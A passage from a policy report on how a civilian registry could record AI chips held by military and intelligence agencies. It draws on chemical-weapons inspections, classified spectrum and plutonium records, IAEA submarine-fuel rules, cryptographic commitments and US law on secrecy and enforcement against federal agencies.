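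The inspectors had not discovered the problem themselves, though. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for complaints about surveillance, found serious failings dating back to late 2014. MI5 had known about them for years while judges approved warrants on the assumption that it was following the rules. An outsider with full legal access can still miss what is happening inside a computer system if nobody explains where to look. A registrar would have the same difficulty checking a cluster's purpose, but less trouble counting its chips.

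The commissioner has no inventory of the agencies' computers, and GCHQ doesn't need a warrant to buy chips. Powers like those over warrants would be useful to a registry only if agencies needed the registry's approval for something they wanted, such as a large purchase.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Each regulator described above belongs to the same country as the agencies it oversees, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets foreigners inspect military bases. It bans chemical weapons and requires each member country to declare the location and quantity of any it holds. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks the declarations and watches the weapons' destruction.

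Any member can also ask for a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a secret base. Foreign inspectors don't have the host's security clearances, so the treaty provides for managed access, in which the host may shield secrets but must still let the inspectors settle the question they came to answer. It works in these steps:

1. A country names a site and the suspected violation. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes three-quarters of its 41 members.
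2. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It can't refuse the inspection, but it can propose a different perimeter around the site and negotiate for up to three days.
3. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors later monitor the exits themselves.
4. The host must let the team inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
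5. The two sides negotiate what the inspectors will see. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present, or let the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.
6. If the host withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item has nothing to do with the suspected violation.
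7. The inspectors have up to 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more. They report what they found and how far the host cooperated, and the council considers whether there was a violation.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 31 of the 41 council members would have to vote to stop an inspection, and the country facing it can't take part in the decision. This makes an inspection much harder to block than under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty, which would give the United States and China a veto.

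If the OPCW finds a violation, it can tell a country to correct it, suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty and refer serious cases to the UN Security Council. It can't fine an army or close a base. The US law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives countries no right to refuse.

No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the full procedure is untested outside exercises. One reason may be that accusing another country invites an accusation in return. The OPCW's experience at military sites comes from monitoring declared weapons. At Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, its inspectors watched the United States destroy nerve agents and mustard agent. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Pine Bluff is one of the bases where the Army is now offering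 land for data centers.

Syria was a harder test for inspectors, who did well at the sites it declared but badly at finding others. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and by the end of that October inspectors had visited 21 of its 23 declared sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach. Ships had removed the last declared chemicals by June 2014. But Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and the OPCW spent years listing gaps in the declaration. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the program.

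### What the cases share, and how AI clusters compare

These regulators have less in common than one might expect. Their subjects, their access to secrets and the rules for exceptions vary:

| Regulator | Danger that led to the law | What inspectors ask | How they get near secrets | Who can grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select Agent Program | Anthrax letters | Does the laboratory hold its agents safely? | Confidential records | The health secretary, in a public health emergency |
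| EPA | Polluted land and water | Does the base handle waste lawfully? | Cleared inspectors | The president, for a year |
| ONR | Radiation accidents | Is the site safe, apart from warhead design? | Cleared inspectors | Ministers, for national security |
| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Abuse of surveillance | Is the intrusion lawful and justified? | Cleared judges and staff | Nobody, for the duty to provide information |
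| OPCW | Chemical attacks | Are there banned weapons? | Managed access | The president, under US law |

Civilian regulators seem more likely to get binding power over military sites when the public can see the hazard. Anthrax, polluted wells and nerve gas had all harmed people before legislators acted, and the public could understand why a soldier shouldn't decide alone whether the precautions were adequate. AI clusters lack such a hazard. Their neighbors may complain about noise, water and electricity, but these have little to do with the dangers a registry is meant to track. Surveillance is also invisible to most people, but Britain adopted its 2016 law after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed how much data the agencies were collecting. A scandal over a secret AI project could prompt similar legislation, but only after the project had been built.

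Even a visible hazard doesn't guarantee that a regulator will get binding powers. The US nuclear safety board deals with plutonium and high explosives, employs cleared experts and has a fairly narrow remit, but Congress only let it advise. Politics evidently mattered as much as the features in the table.

The question is much narrower for AI clusters, as long as the registrar only counts chips. Managed access would suit a count well, because an inspector doesn't need to see a model to confirm that a server contains eight chips. The host could log off every screen and cover the network equipment. If a host declared 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers in a secret hall, but 5% of the servers had no chips, inspectors who opened 60 servers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one empty server.

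Random selection works much worse for a hidden cluster. If a base has 40 buildings and one contains undeclared chips, inspectors who enter 10 at random have a one in four chance of finding it. They would need a clue, such as a power line or a sales record, to choose the right building. Determining what a cluster is used for would be harder still. A chemical test can give a yes or no answer without revealing anything else, but no comparable test yet exists to determine the purpose of an AI training run.

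Clearances are the easiest condition to meet. Civilian inspectors already enter nuclear plants, secret air bases and intelligence offices, and counting chips would expose them to fewer secrets than most of that work does. The main difficulty would be deciding who grants the clearances, because an agency that controls them can delay an inspection.

The Army accepted the Select Agent Program's order even though the program has no exemption for military secrecy, so a high-level exemption is less important than it may seem. But lawmakers might refuse to cover intelligence agencies unless the law allows exemptions in emergencies. The Groom Lake exemption seems safest because it requires a decision from the president every year and covers only disclosure. Letting an agency head grant permanent exemptions, as at Pantex, would be a much weaker safeguard.

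The three regulators with the strongest daily influence each control something needed by the agency they oversee. Fort Detrick can't work with Ebola unless it is registered, AWE can't operate its sites without a license, and MI5 can't lawfully intercept calls until a judge approves. The military, however, can run an AI cluster without anyone's permission. Congress could change that by adapting the pathogen program's transfer rule to bar companies from delivering large numbers of chips to any unregistered buyer, including a federal one. The registrar would then have leverage over future purchases, but not over chips the agency already had.

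## How are military holdings recorded in separate or classified registers?

Some arrangements record military holdings but show a civilian body only a total, a notice or an entry with most of its fields blank. The United States does this for radio frequencies, government computers and plutonium, and international nuclear inspectors have agreed rules for submarine fuel. All of these arrangements could be adapted to AI chips, but the armed forces have a practical reason to register their radios that doesn't apply to chips.

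### Radio frequencies

Two civilian agencies manage the US radio spectrum. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies, states and other users outside the federal government. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, assigns frequencies to federal agencies, including the armed forces.

Federal radio stations have been regulated separately from others since the Communications Act of 1934. Under the text on GovInfo, stations "belonging to and operated by the United States" need no FCC license and use frequencies that the president assigns. The president's power later passed to the Commerce Department. It includes the power to change or revoke an assignment, according to NTIA's *Authority and Organization* (2021), a chapter of its manual for federal users. A civilian agency therefore keeps the separate register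 that contains the military's frequencies.

GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2026) describes how the Defense Department gets a frequency. A request from the Army, for example, goes through these steps:

1. The Army's own frequency office confirms that the mission needs the frequency and looks for conflicts with other military users.
2. The Army sends NTIA the frequency, power, antenna location and expected share of time in use, with a justification.
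3. Representatives of about 20 agencies review the request in a subcommittee that NTIA chairs. The FCC has a seat and can object on behalf of private users.
4. If the request might cause interference, the subcommittee sets it aside while the agencies look for a compromise, such as transmitting at different times.
5. NTIA records an approved assignment in the Government Master File, its list of all federal frequency assignments.

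If the agencies can't agree, the dispute goes to a senior committee that advises NTIA. NTIA then decides, and the losing agency can appeal to the White House budget office. Most requests don't get that far. An NTIA official told GAO that agencies received 92,000 assignments in 2024. The Defense Department holds more assignments than any other agency.

Classified assignments go into the same file with fewer details. Under NTIA's *Preparation of Applications for Frequency Assignment Action* (2021), an agency must put any SECRET information at the end of its application, separate from everything else. The less sensitive part must still include at least these fields:

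- the agency's serial number for the assignment
- the type of request
- the security classification
- the frequency
- the state or country of the transmitter
- a code showing that some data is missing

Someone who can read only that part knows that a federal transmitter in Nevada uses a certain frequency and that the entry is incomplete. The European data center database, by contrast, does not show whether an operator has used the military exclusion.

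The frequency itself stays visible because other users have to avoid it. For AI chips, the equivalent field would be the number of chips. (The manual's instructions for classified applications stop at SECRET, so they don't explain how a Top Secret program registers its frequencies.)

NTIA processes assignments for the master file on a classified network, according to GAO's *Spectrum IT Modernization* (2025). NTIA's *Federal Government Spectrum Use Reports 225 MHz* gives the public much less detail, listing the number and type of federal assignments in each band with a general description of their uses.

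NTIA, a civilian agency, thus already keeps a classified list of military equipment. However, GAO found that NTIA had not assessed its cybersecurity risks across the whole organization and that some of its security plans were out of date.

Conflicts between federal and private users are harder to settle because they involve both the FCC and NTIA. Under the agencies' *Memorandum of Understanding* (2022), each tries to give the other at least 20 business days' notice of any action that might interfere with the other's users. If their engineers can't agree, the dispute can go to the heads of the two agencies. Neither agency needs the other's approval to act, and in 2020 the FCC let the company Ligado build a mobile network despite the Pentagon's objection that it would interfere with GPS.

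The agreement also requires both agencies to keep current lists of their assignments and exchange them "as appropriate". They were due to reassess the agreement by August 2026.

A contractor's station can belong in either the civilian or the federal register. A contractor that owns and operates a station must apply to the FCC, even when the work is for a federal agency. The agency must then confirm that the contract is valid and that the contractor needs the frequency. If a compute registry used the same test, a classified cloud region that Amazon owns and runs would go in the civilian register.

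The armed forces benefit from registering their radios and radars because users on the same frequency can interfere with each other, and an unregistered radar might fail when the Army needs it. Congress has also barred agencies from using the spectrum if they don't pay NTIA's fees. AI clusters don't interfere with each other, so a compute registry would need another incentive, such as the ban on deliveries to unregistered buyers suggested earlier.

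### Government computers

US information security law also treats military and intelligence computers separately, but here civilian agencies lose most of their authority. The boundary depends on the term "national security system", which U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* defines in the preceding section. An information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor operates for it, can qualify in two ways.

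A system can qualify by its function if its use involves intelligence, codebreaking or other cryptology related to national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", but this last category excludes routine business systems such as payroll and logistics.

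A system also qualifies as a national security system if procedures for classified information protect it at all times, whatever it does. The exclusion for business systems doesn't apply here, so a payroll system on a classified network still counts. El Capitan presumably became a national security system by the time it moved to Livermore's classified network.

For ordinary federal systems, the White House budget office oversees security policy and the Department of Homeland Security puts it into practice. Homeland Security can issue a "binding operational directive", which U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2014) calls "a compulsory direction to an agency". A 2022 directive requires civilian agencies to scan their networks for connected devices every seven days. That kind of power over military clusters would be useful to a registry, but Homeland Security's authority does not extend to national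 security systems.

Control of the excluded systems passes to three officials:

- The Secretary of Defense takes over the budget office's main policy powers for systems that the department or its contractors operate, if a breach would have a "debilitating impact" on its mission.
- The Director of National Intelligence gets the same powers over the intelligence agencies' systems.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is the "National Manager" for national security systems, under a presidential directive of 1990. In January 2022 President Biden also let the National Manager issue binding directives to other agencies.

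The law published on GovInfo requires the National Manager to update the security requirements for the intelligence agencies' systems at least every two years and to set deadlines for meeting them. The National Manager is the director of the NSA, so the NSA sets rules for other agencies' computers as well as its own.

The budget office keeps two powers over national security systems: overseeing agencies' compliance with the law and reporting to Congress every year. The reports reveal little. According to the text on GovInfo, evaluations of the intelligence agencies' systems can reach Congress only through the appropriate oversight committees.

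The definition doesn't specify who decides whether a system qualifies. In 2003, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published guidance that leaves the decision to the agency that owns the system, which uses a checklist based on the law. An agency could therefore move a cluster out of civilian jurisdiction by connecting it to a classified network. The cluster's users would then need clearances, but no civilian official would have to approve the change.

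Another section of the same part of the code requires each agency head to maintain an inventory of major information systems, including major national security systems. The agency must update the inventory every year and make it available to GAO. So Congress can require a record of secret computers without giving a civilian regulator control of them. But the inventory would be a poor substitute for a chip count, because one "system" may be a single server or a cluster of 20,000 chips.

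### The plutonium ledger

The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) is the US government's ledger of nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sponsor it jointly. Both NRC-licensed companies and the contractors at NNSA's weapons plants report to it.

NMMSS works much like a bank, with an account for each facility. NRC licensees must report holdings of plutonium or enriched uranium as small as one gram. When material moves, the sender and the receiver each file a report, and NMMSS staff look for differences between them. Each facility also periodically measures its stock and compares the result with its books. NMMSS contains both classified and unclassified records, so participating in the system doesn't automatically give NRC staff access to everything in it.

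This design would suit AI chips because a seller and an agency could report the same delivery to one ledger, even if different officials regulated them. If the seller reported 12,000 chips and the agency reported 10,000, someone with access to both reports would know to look for the other 2,000.

In February 1996 the Energy Department used NMMSS and older site records to publish *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, which gave a national balance up to September 1994. An update in June 2012, *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009*, extended it to September 2009. The reports cover plutonium held by the Energy and Defense Departments, including plutonium in warheads.

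| Metric tons of plutonium | 1996 report | 2012 report |
|---|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 |
| In stock at the end of the period | 99.5 | 95.4 |
| Unexplained difference between books and measurements | 2.8 | 2.4 |

The government could easily explain most of the plutonium that had left its stock by 1994. It had used 3.4 tons in nuclear tests and the bombing of Nagasaki, for example, and had thrown away about as much in waste. The exception was 2.8 tons, the total by which the facilities' measured stocks had fallen short of their records over the years. About 1.2 tons of that shortfall was at the Rocky Flats plant.

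The department attributed the shortfall mainly to poor measurement. Plutonium sticks to pipes and ducts, early instruments could not measure it well in scrap and waste, and clerks made mistakes. These explanations are reasonable, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole a large amount. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so 2.8 tons would be enough for about 350. With an error that large, the department can't use its accounts to prove that no plutonium is missing.

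In 2000, Britain's Ministry of Defence reported that it had about 0.3 tons more military plutonium than its records accounted for. Poor record-keeping can therefore create an apparent surplus as well as a shortage.

The American shortfall was about 2.5% of the plutonium produced or acquired. The same percentage of 10 million AI chips would be 250,000, more than xAI's Colossus contained in March 2025. Chips should be much easier to account for, because they come in whole units with serial numbers and, unlike plutonium, don't leave residue in pipes. If an agency attributed a 2.5% discrepancy in its chip count to measurement error, an inspection would be justified.

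In 1996 the US Department of Energy published a single figure of 66.1 tons for the plutonium in the military stockpile and at the Pantex weapons plant. Because the figure combined the plutonium in usable warheads with the plutonium in stored cores, readers couldn't work out how much each warhead contained. Defense and intelligence agencies could combine their chip counts in the same way.

Publication also depended on who was in office. The 1996 report was part of an openness campaign by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, and the department did not update it until 2012. The department finished a similar report on highly enriched uranium in January 2001 but did not release it until 2006. The 2012 plutonium update was already 33 months out of date when it appeared. That delay hardly matters for plutonium, because the United States had stopped making it for weapons, but at the nine-month doubling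 rate mentioned earlier, the performance of leading AI supercomputers would grow almost thirteenfold in 33 months.

### Submarine fuel and voluntary safeguards

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. Most of these countries have agreements based on a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare its accounts with what they find.

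The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans these countries from making nuclear explosives but not from using nuclear reactors in warships. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement therefore lets a country withdraw material from inspection for a military use that isn't explosive. The procedure has four main parts:

1. The country tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that the use doesn't break any promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that it won't use the material in a nuclear explosive.
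2. The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will stop, as far as they can be identified.
3. The country keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside inspection, and of any exports.
4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. Under paragraph 14, its consent doesn't involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The inspectors would therefore know how much uranium had left their accounts, but not the reactor's design or the submarine's location.

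No country has yet withdrawn material under paragraph 14. Canada might have been the first, but in 1989 it dropped its plan to buy nuclear submarines. Australia and Brazil are now the two test cases.

Australia plans to acquire nuclear submarines under AUKUS, its 2021 security partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States. It expects the first, a used American one, in the early 2030s. The fuel will be highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, but it will arrive inside sealed reactors, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the program. In 2023 it opened formal talks with the IAEA on an arrangement under Australia's version of paragraph 14, and the talks were still going on in 2025. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said any arrangement will go to the agency's Board of Governors. China objects to the plan and has argued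 that all member countries should help decide whether paragraph 14 covers it.

Brazil is building its own submarine and reactor, and plans to use less enriched uranium as fuel. Its inspection agreement, which it shares with Argentina, provides for "special procedures" while material is in use for naval propulsion. Brazil proposed such procedures to the IAEA in 2022, and those talks were also unfinished in 2025. Its case is harder than Australia's in one way, because Brazil will enrich the uranium and make the fuel at home, while Australia will receive a sealed unit. Brazil and the IAEA therefore have to decide at what point in that process ordinary inspections stop.

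A submarine reactor of the type Australia is buying can run for more than 30 years without refueling, and inspectors might not be able to measure its fuel during that time. AI chips, by contrast, go out of date within a few years, and a chip that leaves the civilian record for a military cluster may never return. A compute registry would need proof that the agency had destroyed the chip.

The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed have "voluntary offer" agreements, which let them choose what the IAEA may inspect. The American agreement covers all nuclear facilities except those that the United States decides have "direct national security significance". The United States gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the IAEA usually inspects only a few because it has better uses for its budget. By signing these agreements, the countries accept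 inspections in principle, but the agreements can't provide a complete account of any country's nuclear material.

Britain's nuclear safeguards agreement lets it withdraw civilian material from safeguards for national security reasons. In 1998 the government promised to withdraw only small quantities that were unsuitable for explosives, and to publish the details. The figures it publishes are probably the closest existing equivalent to a public notice each time AI chips leave a civilian register.

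All these arrangements depend on countries declaring their material. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA's older system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system.

### Five designs for AI chips

These precedents suggest four ways to record military AI chips without disclosing everything to the civilian registry, and cryptography offers a fifth. The designs can be combined, and they differ mainly in who can see individual entries.

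| Design | Nearest precedent | What the civilian registry learns | What stays hidden from its ordinary staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching military register | National security systems | That a second register exists, and which chips cross the boundary | Number, location and purpose of military chips |
| Cleared unit inside the registry | NTIA's classified file | Whether the unit's books balance | Individual entries |
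| Declared total | Plutonium reports | One number for all the agencies | Everything about individual clusters |
| Notice when chips leave | Paragraph 14 | How many chips left, of what type and when | Where they went and why |
| Sealed entry | None in regular use | That an agency fixed its entry on a certain date | The whole entry, until someone opens it |

Under the first design, the Defense Department would keep a register with the same fields and threshold as the civilian one. This would be the easiest design for the military to accept because no outsider would read the entries. It would also be the easiest to cheat, because an agency could leave out a cluster and the only people who might notice would work for the same department. The register would still be useful to a later investigator, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee, because falsifying an official record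 is riskier than never making one.

Honest mistakes would be most common at the boundary between the civilian and military registers. If a company owned chips that the Army used, both registers might list them, or neither might. The two offices could prevent this by applying the same rule, such as the spectrum test of who owns and operates the equipment, and by comparing serial numbers for companies with defense contracts.

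With a cleared unit, the civilian registry would hold the military's entries itself. A small staff with clearances would read them on a classified network, compare them with sellers' records and tell the director only whether the two matched. Following NTIA's approach to classified frequencies, the staff could also give their colleagues a partial entry with the number of chips and a code for missing data.

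The comparison with sellers' records would catch simple omissions, but an agency could evade it by buying through a front company that the unit didn't know about. It could also say that a program was too secret for the unit's clearances, or delay the clearances. People with the right experience for the unit would mostly come from the intelligence agencies and might hope to return, so they might hesitate to accuse a future employer. If a spy got into the unit's files, the damage would be worse than with any other design except the military register.

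With a declared total, the agencies would give the registry a single figure, such as the 600,000 chips in the invented country described earlier. An agency could give a false number, and the registry would have no entries to check it against. The agencies could also blame a gap on bad records, as the Energy Department did with plutonium. If the registry accepted a 2.5% error in a total of 600,000, it would overlook 15,000 chips. The registry could instead set a much lower limit and require a recount whenever the difference exceeded it.

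Notices would let the registry calculate the total itself. If the military account starts the quarter with 600,000 chips, and notices show that 30,000 more have left the civilian record, 5,000 have come back and 20,000 have been destroyed, the account should then hold 605,000. This is harder to falsify than a declared total, because the seller or previous owner of the 30,000 chips would also have to report them. It works only if every chip enters the civilian record when it leaves the factory or arrives in the country. Otherwise an agency could buy chips directly from the manufacturer, and there would be no transfer out of the civilian record to report.

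A notice on the day of each transfer would reveal individual purchases to a rival who saw it. The registry could combine each quarter's notices, which would hide most purchases but not a very large one.

An agency could cheat on notices by withdrawing chips for "defense" and then lending them to a company that wanted to avoid limits on training. The registry would know how many chips there were but not who was using them. It could ask the agency for a promise like the one in paragraph 14, not to use the chips for anything the law prohibited, but nobody could check this without access to the cluster. The agency could also report working chips as destroyed, so the registry would need to send someone to watch the destruction or collect the serial numbers.

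### How a sealed entry would work

A sealed entry would let an agency record its chips now and prove later that it had not changed the record. The entry would use a cryptographic commitment, which is like locking a document in a box and giving the box to someone else.

Suppose an agency has 20,000 chips at a base in Nevada on March 31. It writes this entry, *m*, in a standard format and adds a long random number, *r*. It then runs both through a hash function, *H*, which is a public formula that turns any text into a short code, *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*). The agency gives the registry only *c*, and the registry publishes it with the date. Nobody can feasibly work backward from the code to the entry, and the agency can't find a different entry that produces the same code. If the agency later has to reveal the entry, it hands over *m* and *r*, and an inspector recalculates *c* to check whether it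 matches the published code.

Without the random number, a spy could guess the entry by trying every possibility. There might be a thousand plausible sites and a million plausible chip counts, which makes a billion combinations, and a good graphics card can test that many codes in under a second. A 256-bit random number makes the possibilities too numerous for any computer to try.

Arms control researchers have considered this method for nuclear weapons. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed that a country commit to a full declaration of its warheads at the start and open parts of it as trust grows.

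A related kind of commitment would let the registry check a total without opening any entries. For each cluster, the agency calculates *C* = *g*ˣ*h*ʳ, where *x* is the number of chips, *r* is again random, and *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a suitable mathematical system. Multiplying commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the combined number of chips. If an agency had clusters of 5,000, 7,000 and 8,000 chips, it could reveal the total of 20,000 and the sum of the three random numbers. The registry could then confirm that the total matched the three sealed entries without learning the size of any cluster. The agency would also need to prove, using standard techniques, that no entry was negative, because an entry of minus 5,000 would conceal 5,000 chips.

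The number of sealed entries could reveal how many clusters an agency has. The agency could hide this by always filing the same number of entries, say 100, and setting the unused ones to zero.

An agency could seal a false entry, such as one listing 5,000 chips at a site that has 20,000, and the mathematical checks would still pass. To catch this, cleared inspectors would have to open some entries and visit the sites. If 5 of 100 entries were false and inspectors opened 10 at random, they would have a 42% chance of picking at least one false entry. If they drew a new random sample of 10 each year and the same five entries stayed false, the chance would rise to 88% after four years.

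Random checks would not find a cluster that the agency had left out. Sealed entries help in that case only if somebody discovers the cluster another way, perhaps through a whistleblower or a satellite image. The registry could then ask the agency to open its entry for that site. If the agency had not made one before the discovery, it could not invent one afterward. With an ordinary secret file, it might add a page and claim the page had always been there.

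The agency might prepare for this by filing two entries for the same site, one for 5,000 chips and one for 20,000, and opening whichever suited it. A check on the total would make this harder, because the agency would also have to account for the chips in the extra entry.

An agency could also refuse to open an entry or say it had lost the random number. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties to an AI agreement could treat refusing to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself. A registry law could treat a lost number the same way and require the agency to leave a sealed copy of it with a court or a congressional committee.

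## What law would a civilian registry need?

A US president could set up most of a military compute registry without Congress by ordering every agency to report its AI chips to a civilian department. The next president could cancel it just as easily, as President Trump canceled the 2023 order on large computing clusters. A statute is worth having only if it still works when the president and the Pentagon oppose it. Congress can probably require military and intelligence agencies to report, but the statute has to name them. Since June 2026, Congress has probably been unable to stop a president from firing the official who collects the reports.

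### Is the Army a "person"?

Most reporting laws impose duties on any "person". Under the presumption in *Return Mail* (reproduced by FindLaw), that word excludes federal agencies unless Congress defines it differently. A registry's power over the military could therefore depend on how its statute defines "person".

The Defense Production Act, on which Commerce based its 2024 proposal for reporting clusters, lets the president demand reports and records from any person, but its definition of "person" doesn't mention federal agencies. It covers individuals, companies, "any other organized group of persons", and "any State or local government or agency thereof". Congress evidently considered governments when it wrote this list and included only state and local ones. A lawyer for the registry could still argue that the Army is an organized group of persons. However, an energy law elsewhere in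 the U.S. Code defines "person" to include "the government and any agency of the United States", which shows how Congress writes when it wants to cover federal agencies.

The Defense Production Act may not be available for much longer either. Most of it was due to expire on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, would have moved the date to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding law running until the same day was signed in early September. If that law kept the committee's date for the act, most of the act will expire then unless Congress extends it again. A House bill would extend it to 2031, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill 41 to 0. In August the bill had no Senate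 counterpart.

Even a broad definition has to satisfy the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies normally treat as binding. The office assumes that one federal agency cannot take enforcement action against another unless Congress has clearly authorized it by statute. In 1994 it applied that rule to the Fair Housing Act and concluded that the housing department could not bring enforcement proceedings against other agencies.

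The Clean Air Act passed the same test. In a dispute between the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Pentagon, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) concluded that the EPA could fine the military for air pollution. In 1970 Congress told federal agencies to obey pollution rules but left them out of the act's definition of "person", so the enforcement sections didn't apply to them. In 1977 it extended those sections to them by adding "any agency, department, or instrumentality of the United States" to the definition, and a House committee stated its "unambiguous intent" to allow sanctions against federal violators.

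A registry law could copy the 1977 wording. It should also name the Defense Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and every intelligence agency, because some of them have secrecy statutes that a general phrase might not override.

### State registries

States have been quicker than Congress to regulate AI companies, so a state might well create a compute registry first. But the state could not apply its registry to a federal site without Congress's consent. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since the early 19th century the Supreme Court has read this to mean that states can't regulate the federal government's own operations.

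The Court requires Congress to consent very clearly before states can regulate federal facilities. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky wanted federal installations, including the Army's Fort Knox and Fort Campbell, to get state air pollution permits. Congress had already required federal facilities to comply with state "requirements" on air pollution, but the Court decided that this covered limits on emissions, not the duty to apply for a permit. Registration is similar to applying for a permit, so a law requiring agencies to follow state rules on data centers might not oblige them to register. Congress overrode the decision for air pollution in 1977, in the same amendments that changed the meaning of "person".

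In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), a case about the Fernald uranium plant, the Supreme Court drew a similar line for fines. It held that Congress had consented to fines that push a federal agency to obey a court order, but not to fines that punish it for past violations. Later that year Congress agreed to punitive fines for hazardous waste, but it did not change the water pollution law also at issue. A statute that lets states register federal clusters would have to mention registration and, separately, penalties for failing to register.

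A state has more freedom to regulate sellers. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court let the state require liquor suppliers to file monthly reports of what they shipped to two Air Force bases. North Dakota wanted to keep cheap liquor from being diverted from the bases into the local market, which is similar to a registry's reason for tracking chips. A state could try to require similar reports from companies that deliver AI chips to bases, as long as it treated federal customers no worse than others. In 2022 the Court unanimously struck down a Washington state workers' compensation law because it singled out the federal government's workforce at Hanford, the former plutonium complex. Congress could also override a state's reporting rule, and the Pentagon would probably ask it to if the reports covered secret sites.

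### Secrets and the president

The Constitution doesn't mention classified information. The leading case on who controls it, *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), was about a laborer at a submarine base who lost his job when the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court ruled that a civil service board could not review the merits of the denial. It reasoned that the president's authority over national security information comes from his role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

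The executive branch often cites that phrase to argue that Congress can't force it to share secrets. But the Court was interpreting a statute that didn't mention clearances, and it added that courts are reluctant to intrude "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". On this reading, *Egan* applies where Congress hasn't legislated and would not defeat a law that deals with the subject directly. The Supreme Court has not settled whether Congress can order the president to give a secret to a particular civilian office.

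Congress itself has made it harder for a civilian registry to cover the intelligence agencies. The National Security Act makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court read an earlier version of this duty broadly enough to count university researchers who had worked for the CIA as sources. An agency could argue that disclosing the size of its cluster would reveal a method, for example by showing how much intercepted speech it can transcribe in a day.

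The National Security Agency (NSA) has the strongest protection against disclosure. Under section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, nothing in that act "or any other law" requires it to disclose its functions or information about its activities. If Congress passed a registry law that simply covered "all agencies," the NSA could argue that the 1959 act exempts it. Congress would have to specify that the new law applies despite section 6 and a narrower provision that protects facts about the CIA's organization and staff.

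The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has a general right of access to agency records, but that right is limited for intelligence work. If an agency refuses GAO a record, GAO can send a written demand, wait 20 days, report the refusal to the president and Congress, wait another 20 days and sue. It can't sue over records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. In 2010 Congress told the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access. Under that directive, issued in 2011, intelligence agencies should generally withhold information from GAO reviews of core intelligence work, which includes collection, analysis and funding. GAO could probably ask about an intelligence agency's office leases, but it is much less clear that it could ask about chips the agency uses for analysis.

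Lawsuits have not helped GAO much in other areas either. When it sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002 because the head of GAO had no personal stake in the dispute. Congress reaffirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017, but a judge might still find that a statute can't give the head of GAO that stake.

Even so, Congress has given outsiders access to secrets many times. It did so for the nuclear safety board, whose rights it strengthened in the 2020 defense act. It created a court in 1978 to review secret applications for surveillance. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, has a statutory right to classified records. (President Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.)

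The most far-reaching example is the Assassination Records Review Board, which Congress created in 1992 to release files on the killing of President Kennedy. Its five members were historians and lawyers, all private citizens with security clearances. They read CIA and FBI records and could order their publication, and only the president could overrule them. When President George H. W. Bush signed the law, he said a statute could not limit his authority to protect national security information, but the board still did its work.

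A registry would require less disclosure than the release of the Kennedy files did, because it would publish nothing about individual military clusters. But a chip count would be more sensitive in one respect, because it would describe what an agency can do now, while the Kennedy files were about 30 years old.

### One agency fining another

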